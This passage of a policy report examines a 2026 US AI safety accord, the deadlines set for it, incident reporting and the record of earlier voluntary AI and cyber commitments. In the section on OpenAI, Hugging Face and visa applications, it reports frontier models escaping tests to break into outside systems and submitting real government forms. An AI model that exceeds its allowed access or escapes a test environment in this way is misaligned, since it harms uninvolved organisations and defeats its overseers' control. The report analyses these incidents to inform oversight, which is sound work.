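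Reports differ on which company Musk signed for. Mascellino lists xAI, as does Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. When the deadlines came out in December, Stan (2026) listed SpaceX in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so the lists describe the same six signatories.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) notes that other executives were at the White House that day but did not sign. Stan names Microsoft and Amazon among their companies. Both build AI models and run the data centres that other developers depend on.

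The accord's signatories only partly overlap with the developers that have agreed to government testing. Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Four of them, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company, also signed the accord, but Microsoft did not. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no testing agreement with CAISI. An official must therefore check each arrangement separately to find out what a particular developer has promised.

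### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks it breaks no law. The pressure to comply comes from concern for reputation, from the other signatories and from a president who can create difficulties for a company in other ways.

According to Basu, Trump also compared the document to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The comparison is loose, because courts can enforce a constitution but not this accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

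People who supported the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the most capable models, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text can support either view. It states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and that the signatories commit to them regardless.

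Some members of Congress did not want to wait. In the first week of December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI:

- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy;
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act;
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before any advanced model is released. The accord includes none of these powers, so writing its four layers into law would give Congress much less than the bills' sponsors want.

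### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its two heads. By December Ferguson was one of three vice chairs, with Emil Michael, who joined the administration to run the Pentagon's research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who joined it to run the federal personnel office.

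Clayton, as an intelligence chief, is an unusual choice to follow up a pact on corporate controls, but his earlier career helps explain it. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, and the SEC oversees the system of company audits that the accord resembles. Ferguson's presence also matters in practice because the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly claims to have checks it lacks.

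The force had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and started work with a 120-day limit (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from 15 October, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline the companies have accepted. The force will therefore have little time to examine the companies' new standards before the limit expires.

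Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office did much of the work with companies on the August testing framework, so it now deals with the same developers about two sets of voluntary promises, one on what the government may test and one on what the companies check themselves. Joining the two would have advantages. If government testers found that a model could attack a corporate network, for instance, the developer's auditor could check whether the company's internal controls had also detected that capability.

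### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no deadlines. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders met executives from the six companies on 3 December to set some. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also took part. An administration official gave the deadlines to Semafor, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report. The White House published the commitments that evening.

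| Deadline | What each company has committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a process for internal controls, with roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | When the controls must be working |
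| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the six companies' standards must match |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of directors, which will check compliance | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December, so there was as yet no record of companies meeting or missing them.

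Companies must hire auditors by the end of December but need not have minimum standards until the end of January, so for up to a month an auditor may have no agreed standard to test against. If the board committee meets on the day the standards take effect, it will be reviewing compliance with rules that nobody has had time to follow, though the meeting might still help it decide what the auditor should examine.

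Some of the promises are also weaker in the December version. The accord describes a committee that oversees the controls and makes sure the company fixes problems. In the White House statement, as Stan reproduces it, companies "aim to" hold one meeting. IT之家 describes the same item more firmly, as a commitment to establish the committee by 31 January. A company whose board had not met by February could say it had kept the promise as the White House worded it.

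Outsiders will be able to check whether the process and the roadmaps are published by 31 December. They can confirm that a company has hired an auditor if either the company or the auditor announces it. The internal team and the minimum standards are harder to verify, because a company could meet those promises by renaming an existing group and writing down what it already does.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

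The accord's passage on hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. One was that in July 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and its defenders had to deal with an intrusion that no human attacker had ordered.

OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic reported one of its own, before Meta disclosed a case on 6 August. Anthropic disclosed another in September. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Britain's AISI, a government body, had a comparable failure in its own tests in July.

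These incidents happened while developers were deliberately testing what their models could do. That offers some reassurance about ordinary users, who mostly have versions with more safeguards, but it is worse news for the accord's signatories, because developers should be watching most closely during tests.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the story appeared during Altman's conference speech. If the report is right, staff had seen a risk but failed to persuade their managers to act on it. Better monitoring would not have solved that problem, but a board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

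The incidents changed what companies were willing to promise publicly. All six signatories accepted that their models should not access technical systems in unintended ways, which covers both break-ins and lesser intrusions. The accord does not commit them to telling the victim, the other developers or the government if a model does so.

### Anthropic and the visa applications

That omission mattered within two weeks. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The incident prompted what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the task force's first "action". Gold's account appeared on 13 October, nine days after Trump announced the task force and before it had formally adopted its charter.

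The harm seems to have been small compared with a break-in. Anyone can fill in a US visa form online, so a model could submit one without hacking anything. But officials process these applications assuming that a person made them, and a model that sent thousands could waste a lot of their time. The incident also affected a government department, which may explain why the White House responded so quickly.

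A reporting rule that covered only unauthorised access to computers might miss this case, because the State Department invites the public to use its forms. The accord's phrase about accessing systems "in unintended ways" fits better, since Anthropic presumably did not intend its test to reach a real consular office. Any definition of an incident has to include real-world effects that the developer did not plan, even when the model used a service open to everyone.

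By mid-October the force had told AI companies to report incidents of what Stan's headline calls "rogue behaviour". It warned them about late notification, and Stan quotes the sentence "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning was credible without a new law because developers remembered the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

### What a reporting system has to collect

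The planned reporting system is voluntary and covers the behaviour of AI models, including failures in tests that may never affect a customer. The developer would report on its own product and may be the only party that knows what happened, whereas in the disclosure of software flaws, the finder reports a weakness that someone else must repair.

CISA's 2025 playbook already has a checklist that officials could adapt. If a model acted on its own, they would also need to know what instructions it had, which safeguards the testers had switched off, when a human first noticed, and whether the affected organisation knew. The delay before discovery may be the most useful figure, because it measures how well the developer's internal controls worked.

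Near misses are worth collecting too. If a model tries to leave its test environment and a barrier stops it, nobody outside the company is harmed, but another developer may be relying on a weaker barrier of the same design. Companies have the least incentive to report these cases because there is no victim to complain.

American aviation has solved a similar problem with a voluntary reporting system that dates from 1976. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. Pilots report because NASA cannot take away their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, agrees not to use the reports to punish them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection does not cover accidents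 or crimes.

A developer that reports to the Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is telling a group that includes the chairman of the FTC, which can sue companies, and the head of the intelligence agencies, some of which want to use the same models. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report would not hide its identity for long. Developers would probably report more incidents promptly if they were promised that the reports would not be used as evidence for penalties than if they were warned about failures of responsibility.

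A pilot's report usually concerns a mistake that is already over, but a model that has got into an outside system may still be there, so the system's owner needs a warning within hours. A sensible arrangement would have developers urgently notify the affected organisation and a government contact, then send a fuller report, with some legal protection, once they understood the cause. Some laws in the EU and in US states already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so a voluntary system would add most by covering near misses and getting the lessons to other developers.

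### A self-regulatory organisation

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The proposal for an industry self-regulatory organisation goes further and would create a permanent body, funded by AI companies, that writes rules for its members and checks whether they follow them.

The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers. Congress allowed such bodies in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end a business. The government gets the industry's expertise and money but keeps the final say, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

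An AI version could fill several of the accord's gaps. It could define "key areas", replace six sets of minimum standards with one, decide who qualifies as an auditor, and pass incident reports between developers. It could also revise its rules much faster than Congress can change laws, which would partly answer Cairncross's complaint that fixed regulations for AI would be obsolete within days.

Without a law behind it, though, such a body would have trouble punishing anyone. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had fined its own members and organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs. Rival AI companies that jointly cut off a developer for breaking their safety rules would risk a similar case, even if their reasons were better. A developer that disliked the rules could also leave or never join. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did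 not join the accord.

The nuclear power industry is a more encouraging precedent. Months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's plants, grades them and reports the results privately to the member's chief executive. The industry's mutual insurer charges higher premiums for poor grades. Utilities accepted this scrutiny largely because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

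AI developers may share that fear after the incidents of 2026, but their position differs in two ways. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes, whereas an inspector from Google would learn a competitor's secrets at Anthropic or OpenAI. The nuclear institute also worked alongside a federal regulator with the power to close a plant, so a utility that ignored the institute's advice risked action by the regulator. A similar institute for AI would therefore need independent inspectors and the backing of a public authority.

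## What voluntary commitments have achieved

The September 2026 accord is too recent for anyone to measure its effects, but governments have collected similar promises before, and researchers have scored some of them. The best evidence comes from two sets of AI commitments, made in 2023 and 2024, and from two American efforts to improve ordinary cybersecurity.

A voluntary commitment can have three effects. A company may start doing something new because of it, such as setting up a programme to catch employees who try to steal a model. The company may instead write down what it already did, which lets outsiders compare companies but does not by itself make any system safer. Legislators may also use the commitment as a template for a law, so it can matter even if few signatories kept it. Researchers can see from company documents that a practice exists, but to credit the commitment with it,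 they also need to know what the company did before signing or what similar companies did without signing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change. The White House did not set up a system to check progress, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

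Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and counted only evidence published by the companies themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 items for which the team found enough evidence.

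The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. That commitment has three items, and the table gives the scores for five of the companies.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access only for staff who need it | Score |
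|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Palantir | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | 100% |

One item scored the companies on their promise of "a robust insider threat detection program". The researchers gave a point if a company's own documents showed that it had one for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, indicated that it had such a programme. The researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI, and Meta had stated only an intention. Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider-threat detection to customers, but both scored zero because neither had made clear that it used such detection for its own AI systems.

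A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. OpenAI had not promised to publish its methods, and it may have watched for insider theft without saying so. Security teams have a good reason to keep quiet, because details of how they detect theft could help a thief. A point also does not prove that a programme works, since Anthropic received its point based on its own statement that it had one.

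The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. In the results, Palantir gets full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Giving it zero instead lowers the average to 17%. Ten of the other 15 companies had published nothing that earned a point on any of the three weight-security items. Half the companies had no model that generated audio or images, so they also got full marks by default for labelling such content. This raised the average for labelling to 92%, compared with 84% among the other half.

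The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. Two people scoring at random, but awarding the same share of points as in the final results, would have agreed about half the time, so the scores depended considerably on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. One item, for example, is simply whether a company protects children. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

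The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Two extra months are unlikely to explain this gap, since both groups had at least 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the score reflects what companies were doing anyway.

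Sharing non-public information about risks with the government is more likely to be new conduct. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored the point for this, for their August 2024 testing agreements with the institute now called CAISI. The institute was created after the two companies made their commitments, and its creation may explain the agreements at least as well as the commitments do.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

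At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a safety framework explaining how it would recognise and respond to severe risks. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

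Outsiders can check a promise to publish a document much more easily than a promise to guard against insiders. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories published a framework. Of the other eight, six published none: China's 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, France's Mistral AI, America's Inflection AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, the same number as the six plus IBM and Samsung.

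METR (2025) compared all 12 frameworks in March 2025, when xAI's was still a draft. xAI published its final version in August, six months late. If xAI's draft is not counted, 11 companies had delivered a framework by March, one delivered late and eight had not delivered by November.

The increase in published frameworks is good evidence that the Seoul commitments led more companies to write them. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later there were 12, several of them published in the days around the Paris summit. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, so the commitments spread an existing idea. The frameworks do not show whether the other companies changed how they tested or protected their models, because a company can describe old procedures in a new document.

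Some of the frameworks also omit the central promise, which is to halt a model's deployment or development under stated conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the 12 frameworks set such conditions for deployment and eight for development, while Cohere's set neither. Eleven of the 12 made written commitments on the security of model weights, though few companies had shown Wang and colleagues evidence on this.

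### How strong the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the same 12 documents with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each document on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100%. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

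The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best available passage on every criterion would have scored 54%. The biggest gap was in governance, where the best passages combined would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Other industries already use boards, auditors and risk officers, so AI companies seem to have chosen not to promise them. The low scores on analysing risk seem more likely to reflect a lack of known methods, because nobody has an established way to calculate how dangerous a new model is.

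The researchers acknowledge that such a demanding standard made low scores likely. They also judged only what companies had written, so a company could score badly despite having good unpublished procedures, or score well despite ignoring its promises. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check for favouritism.

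Much of the wording in voluntary commitments makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify the most important steps, including a pause in development. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, and singles out only Anthropic and G42 for promising to commission reviews. Anthropic's promised review covered only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures improved safety.

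xAI provides a rare case in which outsiders could check. The company had promised to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

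### Commitments that grew weaker

xAI also removed a promise to have outside experts test its safeguards. Where the draft had said that it "would" do things, the final version often said that it "may". Stelling and colleagues found similar changes at Google DeepMind. Its earlier framework said that the company would update its safety arguments as it learned more, and the next version said it might do so if it considered this necessary. The new version also let the company take account of how much risk a model added beyond what competitors' models already posed. If several developers reason this way, one company's lower standard can justify the next.

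The most prominent change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

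Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its change at length. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain such changes publicly, but they may change only how they meet their commitments. It is debatable whether that covers giving up a firm promise to stop. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so readers can follow them with some effort, but a customer or official who relied on a promise in January could not assume that it still applied in March.

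By July 2026, reviewers had found that OpenAI and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Including xAI, five of the 12 companies had now weakened their promises, the same five that Stelling and colleagues identified as leading in model capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had experts grade nine companies on six subjects for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used published evidence and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C-plus, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B-minus, and only four companies got a C-minus or better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but the experts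 thought these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

A panel's letter grades depend on its standards, and the grade for frameworks rests on only four indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves. The choice of what to measure can also change the ranking. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study of written promises, but behind it in the institute's broader index. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, one day after the June order, so its grades cannot reflect the order's effects.

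### How many organisations use the NIST framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, has a longer record, but organisations can use it without signing anything. Nobody has a complete list of users, so estimates come mainly from surveys. In 2016 Dimensional Research surveyed 338 American security and IT professionals for the security company Tenable, which reported that 84% of the organisations used some security framework and 44% used more than one. Of the respondents, 43% had adopted NIST's framework or planned to within a year, but Friedman, reporting on the survey, warned that actual use might still be low.

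CU Times (2016) reported that 83% of organisations planning to adopt the framework within a year expected to apply some of its controls but not others. This may be sensible, since a small shop and a power company face different threats, but it means that "adopted" can describe very different amounts of work. The survey's sponsor had recently launched a product to help companies adopt the framework. The survey also relied on what respondents said about their own organisations, which is probably a bigger problem than sampling error, since a random sample of 338 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

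NIST later cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that 30% of US organisations used the framework, and a projection that 50% would by 2020. NIST reports that the version published in 2024 had more than three million views and downloads in two years. It also says that millions of organisations have embraced the framework, but view and download counts can't establish that, because one company may download a document many times and someone who reads it may change nothing.

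A company that already follows one of the standards behind the framework can adopt it largely by reorganising its paperwork. Adopting it can still be useful, for example when a bank needs to compare suppliers that use different standards. None of the figures measures whether organisations became harder to attack, and a one-time survey of users cannot measure this.

### The Secure by Design pledge

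In May 2024 CISA asked software makers to go beyond using a common framework. CISA announced that 68 companies had signed its Secure by Design pledge, promising to show measurable progress within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists the seven goals:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password;
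- stop shipping products with default passwords;
- eliminate entire categories of vulnerability;
- get more customers to install patches;
- publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports;
- provide fuller data about known vulnerabilities;
- give customers more information about intrusions.

More than 250 companies eventually signed, according to CISA. The goals are much more specific than "protect children", and an outsider can check some of them, such as whether a company has published a policy. But CISA lets companies choose how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it, and they may start with some of their products and publish a plan for the rest. One company can report how many customers use a second proof of identity while another reports that it has added the option, so their results can't be combined into a measure of the whole pledge.

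After six months, Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the project, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the pledge had "exceeded expectations". Companies that spoke to The Record also described significant improvements. These accounts come from an official with a stake in the pledge and from companies willing to talk about it. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd praised progress reports from Google, Tenable and Trend Micro, but thought a lack of openness from some other signatories had limited the pledge's effect.

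CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to companies' own reports. Amazon Web Services, for example, reported that it had extended its requirements for multi-factor authentication. This presumably made many customers' accounts safer, but Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would begin requiring multi-factor authentication for some administrators. The pledge may have encouraged Amazon to go further or faster. A report of progress since May 2024 does not show how much would have happened without the pledge.

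### Separating new conduct from old

The Seoul frameworks are the clearest case of companies changing what they did, because the promise had a deadline and the resulting documents were public. Researchers could count the documents before and after the promise. They could not make a similar comparison for the security of model weights, because nobody outside the companies had measured it before the White House commitments. CISA could have made such a comparison possible for its Secure by Design goals by asking every signatory for the same few figures at the start and again a year later.

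Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign would also help, but companies often sign because a promise will require little of them, so signatories may do better even if signing changes nothing. In Wang and colleagues' study, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Membership counted for two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 percentage points of the 33-percentage-point gap. The rest could reflect the forum's influence or the greater resources of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

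Voluntary commitments have also served as a template for legislation, an effect that is easier to trace because legislators publish their texts. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR compares passages from the companies' documents with the California law and the EU's code of practice, both of which ask for the thresholds that companies had already begun to define. The influence on legislation lasted even when the companies weakened their own commitments.

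Researchers find it harder to credit a voluntary commitment with later improvements once a law is approaching. The Future of Life Institute notes that the leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines drew near. They may have done so more to prepare for regulators than to keep the promises they made in Seoul.

The September 2026 accord offers a better chance to measure change. Stelling and colleagues' study scored frameworks from all six signatories or companies in the same groups. On internal audit, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and Anthropic 25%. On board-level oversight of risk, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other four no more than 10%. Researchers could score the same points again in 2027, but would need to allow for revisions that companies made before the accord. They should also count the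 auditors and committees that exist, as well as those that companies describe.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters can point first to how quickly companies made voluntary commitments. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, when no US federal law required companies to test frontier models. Within ten months of the Seoul summit, most of the 20 signatories had at least a draft framework, and California had not yet passed its law. Because models improve within weeks, an imperfect promise now may be more useful than a careful statute that takes effect in three years.

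The record supports this argument for publishing documents and joining forums, which companies can do quickly and cheaply. The evidence is much weaker for expensive work such as protecting weights. Companies can also withdraw promises as quickly as they make them. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months and ended six weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic still chose to restrict that model's release, even though its written promise was now weaker. The decision depended more on the company's judgement than on what it had promised, so people who don't trust that judgement have little reason to be reassured.

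Voluntary commitments may also encourage companies to be candid with officials, because an admission does not lead straight to a fine. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic openly explained why it had dropped its promise to pause. But they were only two of the 16 White House signatories, and most of the others earned no points for what they disclosed about weight security. Freedom from penalties does not in itself give companies a reason to be candid. Participation in CISA's indicator-sharing programme likewise fell, even though those who shared had legal protection.

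The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is their reach. CISA cannot order a private software company to stop using default passwords, but more than 250 companies agreed to work on such problems. No single legislature could have regulated all the companies that joined the Seoul commitments, which came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates published frameworks, and G42 promised annual external audits, which few American developers did. The commitments also gave researchers and smaller companies examples to copy. For 16 of the 65 criteria in Stelling and colleagues' study, the best passage came from a company outside the five leading developers.

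The commitments had less reach than the list of signatories suggests. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Companies with less powerful models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to keep them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time, but said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Later events support both parts of his view. Companies accepted obligations that no government could then impose on all of them, but several of the most important companies loosened the most demanding ones when competition increased.

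## What happened when voluntary cyber rules became binding

Some older cyber rules have clearer before-and-after records than the AI commitments of 2023 and 2024. The United States advised pipeline operators on security for years before making much of the advice compulsory, and Britain did the same with makers of internet-connected devices. American rules on patching allow a different comparison, between agencies that had to follow a list of urgent repairs and organisations that could ignore it.

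### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. Congress authorised binding rules in 2007, but TSA did not think them necessary and relied on voluntary guidelines until 2021. It issued security guidelines for operators in 2011 and expanded their coverage of cybersecurity in 2018. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) reports about 260 reviews of pipeline companies since 2003 and about 800 of critical facilities since 2009, using the guidelines as the standard.

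In December 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported weaknesses in the voluntary programme. It found that TSA had no process for deciding when to update its guidelines and needed to update its method of assessing risk. GAO made ten recommendations.

In May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack hit Colonial's business computers. According to GAO, the company then disconnected some of the systems that monitor and control the pipeline, to keep the attackers out. Colonial shut 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week, and drivers queued for petrol along the East Coast. The company had earlier postponed a voluntary TSA review of its network security. Its chief executive blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

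TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, using an emergency power that lets it skip public consultation. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA within 12 hours (later 24) and compare their practices with the existing voluntary guidelines. On 19 July TSA also required specific protections against ransomware, a review of each operator's network design and a plan for responding to attacks.

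A backlash from operators forced TSA to revise the July directive, according to The Record. TSA concluded that its detailed instructions had limited operators' ability to adapt the measures to their own equipment or use newer measures. For instance, a fixed deadline for patches suits an office laptop better than a computer that controls pumps, because engineers may be able to restart the pump computer only during planned maintenance. TSA had also restricted access to the July directive as sensitive security information. It lifted that restriction when it rewrote the directive a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), though the information operators submit remains confidential.

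The version that took effect on 27 July 2022 sets four outcomes:

- the pipeline's control systems can keep running safely if an attacker gets into the office network, and the reverse;
- only authorised people can reach critical systems;
- the operator continuously watches for intrusions;
- the operator patches critical systems promptly, starting with the most serious risks.

Each operator writes a plan for achieving these outcomes and must follow it once TSA approves it. For example, an operator might leave an old pump controller unpatched for a time if it isolated the controller and TSA accepted the reasons. Every year, operators must also rehearse their response to an attack and report on how well their protections work. TSA clarified in 2024 that an operator remains solely responsible for complying even if it hires a security company to do the work.

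The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the directives should strengthen operators' defences if implemented, but that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time (DHS OIG, 2023). HSToday reports that several critical operators had missed one or more requirements of the July 2021 directive. TSA had sent warning notices and agreed action plans with operators, but it had no formal system for tracking unmet requirements and could not easily tell the auditors which ones remained.

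The inspector general also wanted TSA to replace the directives, which it has to renew each year, with a permanent regulation. TSA agreed and aimed to publish the final rule by September 2024, but that November it published a proposal instead. According to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, operators were still working under the directives in January 2026.

The proposal would cover 115 of about 2,105 pipeline systems and cost their owners $580 million over ten years, or about $5 million per system. It would also cover railways, bringing the total cost to $2.16 billion. TSA would spend $14 million of that, less than 1%, on its own oversight, which is a small sum for an agency that auditors had criticised for poor follow-up. TSA describes the benefit as a "potential reduction" in the risk of a successful attack and the damage from it.

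Pipeline security probably improved after 2021, but the directives may not be the only cause. Every operator had just seen an attack close a competitor for a week, and boards and insurers had reason to demand better protection whatever TSA did. A long period without another shutdown is also weak evidence that the directives worked, because such shutdowns were rare before 2021. The smaller pipelines outside the directives could help separate these effects, because their owners saw the same attack but received only advice. Comparing how quickly each group adopted the same protections would be more informative than counting attacks. The comparison would still need to allow for size, because TSA chose the critical systems by risk and their owners may have more money for security.

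### Connected devices in Britain

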